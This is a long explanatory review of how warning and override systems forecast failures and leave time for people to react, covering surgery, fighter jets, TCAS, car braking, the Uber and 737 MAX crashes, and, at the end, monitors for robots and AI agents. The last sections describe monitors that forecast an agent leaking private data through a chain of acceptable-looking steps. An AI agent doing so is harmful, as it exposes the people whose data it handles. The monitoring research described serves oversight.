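Unlike sleeping patients, who miss alarms, an anaesthetist is awake, trained and next to the monitor. The Hypotension Prediction Index, from Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pressure wave in a patient's artery during surgery and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of hypotension (low blood pressure) in the next few minutes. Hypotension here means an average arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute. The anaesthetist decides how to treat the patient.

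Two randomised trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index in 2020 reached different results. Wijnberge and colleagues, in *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, analysed 60 patients in Amsterdam. The median patient spent 8 minutes in hypotension with the index and 33 minutes without it. Maheshwari and colleagues, in *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery*, found no difference in hypotension among 214 patients.

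One reason is that clinicians in the second trial didn't treat the patient after about half of the alerts. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that the warning was too short, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or clinicians ignored the alert. A later analysis included only episodes where clinicians acted, and found less hypotension in the index group. But clinicians chose when to act, so that comparison is no longer randomized.

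The other reason is that care without the index already left little hypotension to prevent in the second trial. Both trials measured how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole operation. With the index, the medians were similar, at 0.10 mmHg in Amsterdam and 0.14 mmHg in the second trial. Without it, the median was 0.44 mmHg in Amsterdam but still 0.14 mmHg in the second trial.

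Critics doubt that the index forecasts much. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argue in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* that its validation took examples without hypotension only from periods when pressure was above 75 mmHg. Any reading between 65 and 75 was therefore followed by hypotension in the validation data, and a simple alarm on current pressure would also have appeared accurate. Davies and colleagues (2024), whose group included employees of the manufacturer, replied with an analysis that ran forward from each alert instead of backward from each episode, and found similar accuracy. An anaesthetist can already see the current pressure, so the useful test is how much the index adds to that reading.

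Fewer minutes of hypotension may not help patients. In a 2025 trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, with more than 900 patients having abdominal surgery, treatment guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index did not significantly reduce moderate or severe kidney injury.

Automatic treatment does not depend on a clinician responding to an alert. In *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management Reduces Intraoperative Hypotension in Intermediate- and High-risk Surgery* (Joosten and colleagues, 2021), a computer adjusted the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, and advised on fluids. Among 38 patients, those with the computer spent a median of 1.2% of the operation with pressure more than 10% below their normal level, compared with 21.5% for those whom clinicians treated manually. The computer responded to measured pressure and needed no long forecast, because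 it could make small corrections continuously. But giving noradrenaline automatically is harder to justify than stopping insulin automatically. Pressure can fall because the patient is bleeding, and a machine that uses a drug to keep pressure normal could hide the bleeding from the person who has to stop it.

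## Aircraft and cars in service: records and accident reports

Since 2014 the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), an override that pulls an F-16 fighter away from the ground in the last seconds before a crash if the pilot doesn't. It addresses accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into terrain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, puts these at 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lyons, Ho and colleagues name spatial disorientation and loss of consciousness from high g-forces among the causes. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond with the wrong command.

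### Waiting until the pilot would have acted

Auto-GCAS continually compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map and calculates an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up. Design notes from the FAA VAIL Project distinguish this from extending the aircraft's current path. Any steep dive would hit the ground if continued, so the current path is a poor guide to danger. If the escape path clears the terrain, Auto-GCAS does nothing. When the escape path is about to touch the terrain, the system warns the pilot, flies the manoeuvre if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

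The system therefore has to forecast only its own manoeuvre, which engineers can model from test flights, and not the pilot's next action. A machine in the balancing rig could have waited in the same way.

An invented example shows how waiting keeps false interventions rare. A fighter dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. It loses about 137 metres more during a 5 g pull-up. An automatic system can wait to act until the aircraft is a little above 137 metres. A warning that gives the pilot 2 seconds to respond has to come at 337 metres. A pilot on a practice attack who always pulls out at 250 metres will hear that warning on every pass, although nothing is wrong, and will never trigger the automatic pull-up.

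Waiting also leaves almost no margin for error. If the ground is mapped 50 metres too low, the pull-up in this example starts half a second too late.

The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters, describes the second as activating only when needed to prevent a ground collision. According to the FAA VAIL Project, this order means that the system does nothing when it is unclear whether the danger is real or whether the system can help. This is because needless pull-ups can distract or disorient pilots and may lead them to switch the system off. The pilot can also override a pull-up, according to Defence Blog. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) attribute part of the system's success to close agreement between its engineers and the test pilots.

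The ranking creates a risk, because a system that does nothing when its estimates are uncertain will also do nothing when a sensor fault causes the uncertainty, even though the pilot may be relying on it.

A system that acts late can still intervene unnecessarily often if it doesn't suit the aircraft. When researchers tested one version for light aircraft, it activated unnecessarily on more than 30% of flights, mostly around airports. Light aircraft fly low and slowly on purpose, so the escape path is often close to the terrain on a normal flight.

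### Counting the pilots saved

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count of saves, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the difference is probably due to one more save in the time between their publication. Both organisations helped develop the system.

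A count like this is stronger evidence here than it would be for most safety systems, where nobody knows whether the person would have recovered unaided. Auto GCAS acts so late that an unaided recovery is easier to rule out. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a trainee who was unconscious when the system pulled his aircraft up, and there is little doubt that he would otherwise have crashed. Air Force Magazine reports another early save, split seconds before impact during a steep strafing attack. That pilot was presumably awake and might have started to pull up, but there was almost no time left for that to work.

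The counts leave out needless pull-ups, so we can't use them to work out how many there were for each pilot saved. The laboratory says that Auto-GCAS is capable of preventing 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s have had no such accidents since the system was introduced. This is stronger evidence because it describes results in service, although it depends on how investigators classify a crash in which the system was switched off or had lost its navigation data.

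### TCAS leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot

Airliners carry a system with a similar purpose, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), but it only advises the crew. It tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes its two stages. A "traffic advisory", issued 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the situation gets worse, a "resolution advisory" follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, with a spoken command such as "climb, climb". The pilot is supposed to disconnect the autopilot and follow the command by hand.

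To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS simulates both. Each simulation assumes that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of a g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. The effect of a different delay is easy to calculate for an aircraft in level flight that receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before the collision.

| Delay before the aircraft responds | Height gained by the time of the collision |
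|---|---|
| 1 s | 560 ft |
| 5 s (the assumption) | 460 ft |
| 10 s | 335 ft |

Each second of delay loses 25 feet, however many seconds have already passed. The loss is steady, as it is with an approaching car, so delay does much less harm than in the rig, where the loss is exponential. A pilot who takes twice as long to respond as TCAS assumes still gets almost three quarters of the height.

Kuchar and Drumm explain that TCAS doesn't fly the manoeuvre itself because it can't detect bad weather, terrain or aircraft without transponders, and has no data on what air traffic control has told the crew. Auto-GCAS has an easier task because the ground is fixed, while other aircraft move and receive instructions from air traffic control.

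### How pilots respond to TCAS

TCAS assumes that pilots start responding to a climb advisory within 5 seconds and reach 1,500 feet per minute. Kuchar and Drumm checked this using radar around Boston and found that only 13% of responses between June 2005 and January 2006 met both assumptions. In 63% of cases the pilot went the right way but reacted too slowly or too gently. In the other 24% the aircraft moved in the opposite direction to the advisory.

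Some of the pilots who went the opposite way probably saw the other aircraft and judged, often correctly, that the advisory was unnecessary. Boston aircraft received about one advisory every 116 flight hours, partly because controllers there let pilots keep themselves apart by sight in clear weather.

The larger European data set covers nine million flight hours. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) scored each response by the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) added a second method in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, a later edition of the full study. This method allows for a 5-second reaction and for the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

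| Response after 8 seconds | Original method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No response | counted above | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers, cites the original figures and warns that 34% of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. The second method shows that this figure is mostly an effect of the scoring. Two thirds of European advisories tell a climbing or descending aircraft to level off. A typical climb rate in these cases is 2,100 feet per minute. At that rate, a pilot who reacts in exactly 5 seconds and then responds as TCAS expects will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute 8 seconds after the advisory, and the original method may count that as opposite.

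Even by the generous method, pilots flew nearly half of the advisories incorrectly. They did worse on commands that required more of them, correctly flying about 62% of level-off advisories but only 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories. Of 22 pilots who were flying level when told to climb, 15 had not noticeably responded after 8 seconds. Airline crews flew 59% of advisories correctly, compared with 40% for business-jet crews.

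Pilots' own accounts are more favourable. In a survey of 3,800 pilots for EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, respondents said they had not followed 15% of advisories, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. That is close to the 10% that the radar study classifies as no response or an opposite response. The survey seems to miss weak responses, and a pilot who climbs too gently may well remember having complied.

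Drozdowski and Michalski note that airlines regularly check their own crews' compliance but usually don't share the results. In *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, IATA announced that it would add the second method to its shared data service in 2025. If only willing airlines take part, the figures may still overstate compliance across the industry.

#### Why ignoring an advisory usually works

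European aircraft received one advisory every 6,567 flight hours. Kuchar and Drumm put the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at one every 100 million flight hours. Even if TCAS had been preventing nine out of ten collisions, only about one advisory in 1,500 would have been for an encounter that would have ended in a collision without TCAS. This figure is very rough because the rates cover different fleets and years, but it means that a pilot can ignore advisories for an entire career without learning that doing so is a mistake.

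Under the expected-cost rule, such a low probability would not justify most overrides. It is enough for TCAS because a needless climb of a few hundred feet does little harm.

The value of correct responses is harder to measure. In the closest European encounters, the pilots who followed a descend advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 393 feet (five encounters), compared with 250 feet (nine encounters) for those who did not respond. Michalski and Drozdowski say that a full safety assessment would also need an estimate of the separation without TCAS, which radar can't supply.

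Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that most simulations give every encounter the same probability of a correct pilot response. If pilots respond worst in particular kinds of encounter, such simulations can underestimate the risk in those encounters.

### A forecast that assumed obedience

On 1 July 2002 two aircraft with working TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian Tupolev to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the other aircraft, a DHL cargo jet. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended, and they collided about 35 seconds after the advisories.

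TCAS can reverse its commands if a manoeuvre isn't working. The Tupolev's unit was responsible for any reversal, and according to Kuchar and Drumm its forecast showed adequate separation until the last few seconds. The unit had plenty of lead time and good measurements, but its forecast assumed that the pilot was climbing as instructed, when the aircraft was descending. Giving the DHL jet responsibility probably wouldn't have helped, because another rule blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height.

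Researchers funded by Eurocontrol proposed that TCAS should check how the aircraft is moving and stop assuming that the pilot is following its instructions if the movement doesn't match them. They had found ten events with this mismatch and estimated that more than fifty a year occurred in Europe, enough to cause a collision about every four years.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus has linked TCAS to the autopilot on some aircraft, so the autopilot flies the advisory without waiting for the pilot. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research body, has studied extending this to all aircraft types with TCAS, because pilots often don't respond the way TCAS was designed for. The study also examined issuing the first advisory later. This might be possible because an autopilot that responds in 1 second instead of 5 can receive the advisory 4 seconds later and still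 gain the same height (see the height table). Some conflicts will resolve themselves in those 4 seconds.

The airline pilots' federation IFALPA accepts automatic execution of TCAS advisories, provided that pilots can still fly them by hand and the system stays inactive below 1,500 feet above the ground, where take-offs and landings would trigger it needlessly. With automatic execution, a slow or startled pilot no longer delays the manoeuvre. A pilot who knows about a mountain that TCAS can't detect can still refuse the manoeuvre by disconnecting the autopilot.

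### Automatic emergency braking

Crash records allow a direct comparison between systems that only warn the driver and systems that also brake. In a 2017 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a forward collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than the same models without it. Cars with a warning and automatic emergency braking did so 50% less often. The simulator studies had shown that an early warning can prevent many collisions, but on the road, adding automatic braking nearly doubled the reduction.

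Cicchino also found that cars with both systems were struck from behind 20% more often. The reduction in front-end crashes was larger, but some of the harm had shifted to the driver behind, who gets no warning that the car ahead is about to brake automatically.

A larger study in 2025 by the Partnership for Analytics in Research in Traffic Safety, in which car makers pool data with the US government, found that automatic braking cut such front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those of 2021 to 2023. It cut pedestrian crashes by only 9%. These comparisons can't show which crashes the brakes prevented. They also depend on how well the researchers allow for differences between drivers, since people who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully.

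False braking is much harder to count. In 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigations into unexpected braking, covering about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints and about 416,000 Teslas after 354. That is about one complaint per 6,100 Hondas and one per 1,200 Teslas. But most drivers who experience false braking never complain to NHTSA, and press coverage prompts others to do so, so the figures don't give a rate of false braking or even a reliable ranking of the two makes.

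#### Why speed makes false braking more likely

The last moment to steer depends much less on speed than the last moment to brake. Suppose a car can brake at 0.9 g and can move 2 metres sideways by accelerating sideways at 6 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.6 s before impact | 0.8 s before impact |
| 62 mph | 1.6 s before impact | 0.8 s before impact |

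At 25 mph, the car can wait until it is too late to steer clear and still stop in time. A driver who hasn't acted by then isn't going to avoid the crash, so automatic braking is as well justified as an Auto-GCAS takeover. At 62 mph, the car has to brake while an ordinary driver could still be planning to pull out and overtake. In this simplified model, the change between these two cases comes at about 32 mph.

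In the US, a 2024 NHTSA rule requires automatic braking on all new light vehicles by September 2029, and the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. The rule also includes two tests for false braking, in which the car drives over a steel plate and between parked vehicles. These tests cover familiar causes of false alarms but not a driver who is about to overtake. In January 2025 the manufacturers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule, arguing that available technology can't meet it in practice.

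### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the car and the operator did.

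| Time before impact | Speed | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 44 mph | | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
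| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Classifies her as unknown, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for 1 second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | 37 mph | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the system forecast the collision only 1.2 seconds ahead. Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also had no category for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

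#### What the suppressed second cost

Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms could cause violent braking for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the second began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a human to respond.

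The car's braking limits contributed at least as much to the crash as the suppression did. The system could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and it increased braking so gradually that it took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Under those limits, it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. If it had started 1.2 seconds before impact, without any suppression, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

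The car could have braked much harder. Police put the average deceleration it could achieve there at 0.92 g. If full braking had been commanded 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to take hold, the car would have hit at roughly 19 mph. But the system was designed not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision. That design gave no weight to reducing the impact speed, although halving it could have saved a life.

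By this estimate, the car had about 3.5 seconds to spare when its radar first detected her. Waiting for better evidence would have been reasonable then, if the system had kept the evidence it gathered. With 1.2 seconds left, the system waited another second, which used up nearly all the remaining time.

#### What the operator could have done

The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator in this crash turned the wheel about a second after looking up and braked about 0.7 seconds after that. Those are ordinary reaction times for a surprised driver, so the delay came from her looking away from the road. She had looked down toward the console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

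The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing one. It also calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. If so, designers have to expect it, and an emergency plan that depends on the operator already watching is unreliable. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes while its system was driving, which removed the only backup that did not depend on her.

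Uber later changed the system to keep an object's tracking history, brake at the maximum it allowed even when a collision was unavoidable, and run alongside Volvo's safety systems. A crash report shows the harm from the suppression rule on one night. Judging the rule as a general policy would also require the number of needless emergency stops it had prevented, which accident investigators don't collect.

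### The 737 MAX and an override that kept coming back

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The version in service used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

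On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. According to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), the angle-of-attack sensor had left a repair shop with an error of about 21 degrees. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

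On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019) gives readings of 74.5 degrees from the left sensor and 15.3 from the right. The crew switched off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

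#### Four seconds to notice a mistake

An override is supposed to act without waiting for a human to react, but when the override is a mistake, a person has to react in time to stop it. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots doing so quickly. The US House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that federal guidance let the company assume a response within 4 seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic.

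MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees by the time a pilot responded if that took 4 seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if it took 10.

The 4-second assumption also depended on pilots recognising the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew. But a runaway stabiliser keeps moving, while MCAS stopped whenever the pilot used the trim switch and started again 5 seconds after the pilot released it. At the same time, the faulty sensor triggered a stall warning and made the speed readings disagree. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no description of it to compare with what they saw. Casner's 747 pilots also had trouble recognising emergencies that took an unfamiliar form.

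#### Evidence that the machine ignored

MCAS responded to each activation as if it were the first. It should have given less weight to its sensor reading after a pilot had firmly corrected it twenty times, and also because a second sensor differed by 59 degrees. The pilot's resistance alone would not have proved the reading wrong, since the pilot might have been disoriented, but the second sensor would have, or at least it would have shown that the first could not be trusted.

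A false intervention also does more harm when it repeats. A single push of the nose is a nuisance that a trained crew can correct, but one that returns every few seconds takes up the crew's attention, leaves less time to find the cause, and moves the aircraft further from balance whenever a correction falls short. A safety analysis that considers only one activation will therefore greatly underestimate the harm.

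Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in November 2020, the Federal Aviation Administration required changes to the forecast and the override. MCAS now compares the two sensors' readings and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and the pilot can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Pilots' response time still matters, but they no longer have to find a switch within seconds to avoid a crash.

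## Failure predictors for robots and AI agents

Most monitors in aircraft and cars track a person who is flying or driving. A robot or AI agent does the work itself while a person supervises, so the monitor has to forecast the machine's mistakes. The supervisor may be paying less attention than a pilot, but the machine can often stop and wait.

### A guidewire in a vein

Brain-computer interfaces read brain signals and pass them to a computer. Doctors can implant some of them through the veins, without opening the skull, by steering a guidewire and a catheter under X-ray. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller to do the steering and tested it in 1,000 simulated attempts and 20 physical runs through 3D-printed veins.

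At every control step, a separate network estimated the probability that the attempt would fail within the next 20 steps, and it gave a warning when that probability reached 50%. In simulation, 450 steps take about 60 seconds, or about 0.13 seconds per step.

| Simulated route | Failures detected | False alarms in successful attempts | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch, familiar veins | 36 of 36 | 5 of 214 | 23 steps (3.1 s) |
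| Second stretch, familiar veins | 4 of 4 | 2 of 246 | 22 steps (2.9 s) |
| First stretch, new veins | 144 of 145 | 7 of 105 | 27 steps (3.6 s) |
| Second stretch, new veins | 21 of 21 | 2 of 229 | 22 steps (2.9 s) |

The network detected 99.3 to 100% of failures, but these may have been easy to forecast. Robertshaw and colleagues don't specify what counted as the moment of failure, and the only cut-off they describe for simulated tests is the limit of 450 steps. Successful attempts took 10 to 13 seconds on average, so one still running after 57 seconds was almost certain to time out. The network also received a measure of the attempt's progress as an input. If most failures were timeouts, elapsed time alone could have predicted them nearly as well.

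The lead time is also a poor indicator of when the trouble began. On the first stretch through new veins, failed attempts covered only 8.4% of the route on average, with little variation, so the guidewire had probably got stuck long before the warning.

On the physical testbed, 14 of the 20 runs succeeded. The estimated risk rose before failures, but it was also high in runs that went well. In successful runs on the first stretch, the average estimate stayed above the warning threshold for much of the later part. On the second stretch, it rose to roughly 40–60%. The researchers don't give a false-alarm rate for the physical runs, and with so few runs it would be very uncertain. They suspect that the wire's movements, the timing or the positions taken from X-ray images differed from the simulation. The physical robot was also slower, so the 3-second lead time doesn't apply to it.

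The robot could also act on its own forecast. If the estimate stayed above 80% for six consecutive steps, the robot pulled the guidewire back for ten steps. At the simulated speed, waiting for those six steps would use up about a quarter of the lead time. The researchers ran no matching attempts without the retraction, so nobody knows whether it helped. They point out that it could prolong the procedure, repeatedly rub the wire against the vein wall, or interrupt an attempt that was about to recover. They recommend comparing an operator alone, an operator with warnings, and an automatic response.

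### Robots that learn from examples

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Monitors for these robots often recognise a failure in progress instead of forecasting it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this limit for its monitor, Sentinel, which looks for erratic movements and lack of progress on the task.

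How often a robot replans limits how quickly a monitor can react. The robots in *SAFE* (2025) plan a batch of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, and the monitor estimates the risk of failure from data recorded at each new plan. If a robot replans once a second and a cup slips just after a new plan, the monitor may not detect the slip for almost a second, and the human response time begins only after that.

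*FailureSpot* (2026) distinguishes reactive monitors, which evaluate what the cameras have already recorded, from proactive ones, which check a planned movement before the robot makes it. A proactive alarm comes before the movement, but possibly by no more than one batch of planned movements. That is enough time for a robot arm to halt itself, but too little for a person to react.

*SAFE* labels each recorded run only as a success or a failure, so its labels don't show when a failed run went wrong. *FailureSpot* attributes poorer detection and timing to noisy labels, and instead trains and tests its monitor moment by moment.

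Earlier alarms can again be less reliable. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals, one of which detects failures earlier but less accurately than the other. The early signal tends to work better when the robot keeps retrying the same action, while the other tends to work better when the robot makes fast, jerky movements. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. Where stopping is safe, a designer could use the early signal to pause the robot, then wait for the more accurate one before doing anything more disruptive.

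### A day's notice for failing chips

In a computing cluster, failures can take hours to develop, and human reaction time hardly matters. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, a system that forecasts failures of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, at the technology company ByteDance. Falcon reads temperature, power draw and error counts. An alarm counts as correct if the GPU fails within 48 hours, the time operators wanted for inspecting it or moving its work elsewhere.

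The table shows the results for one type of fault, the remapping failure, which concerns the chip's replacement of damaged memory.

| Method | Median lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTime | 27.5 h | 18% | 31% |
| Falcon | 22.0 h | 61% | 42% |
| Transformer | 17.0 h | 31% | 31% |
| LSTM | 2.8 h | 34% | 89% |
| An earlier GPU predictor | 1.1 h | 7% | 8% |

ChatTime warned 5.5 hours earlier than Falcon but raised about 4.5 false alarms for each correct one, compared with 0.6 for Falcon. An operator who needs an hour to move the work gains nothing from the extra time. The method with the shortest lead time had the worst precision, so the table doesn't show that earlier warnings are always less precise. For overheating, Falcon had both the longest lead time and the highest precision.

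When a monitor can forecast a failure hours ahead, there is time to wait for confirmation. Falcon warns only when several of its recent risk estimates are high. Without that rule, recall for remapping failures rose from 42% to 69%, but precision fell from 61% to 29% and the median lead time was an hour shorter. The same rule would do far more harm in the balancing rig, where every 20 ms matters.

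ByteDance then ran a version of Falcon for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs. It raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. The company keeps the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many Falcon missed. After an alert, operators move the work to other machines and test the suspect one. If the tests find nothing, the machine can go back into service. A false intervention therefore takes some labour but is easy to reverse, like a needless pause in an insulin pump.

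Other faults in computing leave less time. Riganelli, Saltarel and colleagues (2021), in *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, introduced faults into a cloud-based phone and messaging service. Their monitor forecast failures from overused processors a median of 134 minutes ahead, but failures from too many user requests only 15 minutes ahead. It caught 74% of the processor failures and 52% of the request failures. Fifteen minutes is plenty for someone watching the screen, but it may not be enough if they have other alerts to deal with first.

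### Timing terms for software agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The timing terms apply to agents with a few changes.

| Term | In a software agent |
|---|---|
| Lead time | Steps until the harmful action, and the time those steps take |
| Point of no return | Last moment before an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file |
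| Human response time | Noticing the alert, reading what the agent has done and deciding, plus any wait while the person handles other alerts |
| Override | The monitor pauses the agent or blocks an action |
| False intervention | Stopping a run that would have ended well |

A designer can use a lead time in steps to judge whether a machine can intervene before the harmful action, but needs the lead time in seconds to judge whether a person can. Three steps might take two seconds if the agent is opening files and twenty minutes if it is running a long series of tests.

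### Forecasting a data leak

An AI agent can cause harm through a series of steps that may each look acceptable. For example, it could leak private data by reading customer records, saving a summary and emailing it outside the company. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to forecast such leaks before the last step.

Their monitor keeps track of the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. From these it assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Recorded runs supply a table P of the probabilities of moving from one level to another in a single step. Multiplying the table by itself h times gives the probability of a violation within h steps:

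P(violation within h steps, starting from level i) = the entry of Pʰ in row i, column "violated"

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities separately for four types of task, using simulated office and programming jobs. In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs.

The type of task could explain almost all of that accuracy. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 system administration or debugging runs. A rule that simply flagged every communication and data-handling run would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set of 357 runs and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The monitor caught 95% and wrongly flagged 12%. It may still be better at showing when in a run the danger arises.

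The definition of a violation also makes forecasting easier. If an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an email, the run counts as a violation even if the agent removed everything private first, because the rules are based on which tools it used, not what it wrote. An agent asked to email a summary of customer feedback is therefore likely to commit a "violation" just by completing the task. The monitor's input comes from the same kind of rules.

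Dhodapkar and Pishori call a risk level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. At that level, a violation is likely if nobody intervenes, but the monitor can still prevent it by blocking the email before it goes out. The term therefore has a different meaning here than in the timing margin.

### Lead time before what?

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether an agent will fail at its task. The designer chooses how far ahead the monitor looks, for example three steps. Huang and colleagues note that this horizon is not a guaranteed lead time, just as the 800 ms in the balancing study was only a maximum. Looking further ahead produced earlier warnings, but on one of the four sets of tasks it also reduced recall at every finite horizon.

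With a threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the tasks. Its lead times appear to be fractions of the run's length. If so, its first alert came with 15% to 39% of the run remaining, or 3 to 8 steps in a 20-step run.

These lead times are measured to the end of the task, but the damage may come earlier. Suppose an agent deletes an important file at step 8, the monitor raises an alert at step 13, and the run ends in failure at step 20. The lead time is seven steps, but the alert comes five steps after the harm. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) trains its monitor on a better marker, the first critical error that the agent doesn't later correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) goes further, using 1,000 action sequences to test whether a model can foresee an unethical act from the harmless-looking steps before it.

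A failure detector can score well on standard accuracy measures and still give no early warning. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied a simple failure in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. A rule based only on response length identifies these failures almost perfectly, but it triggers at the very end of the response.

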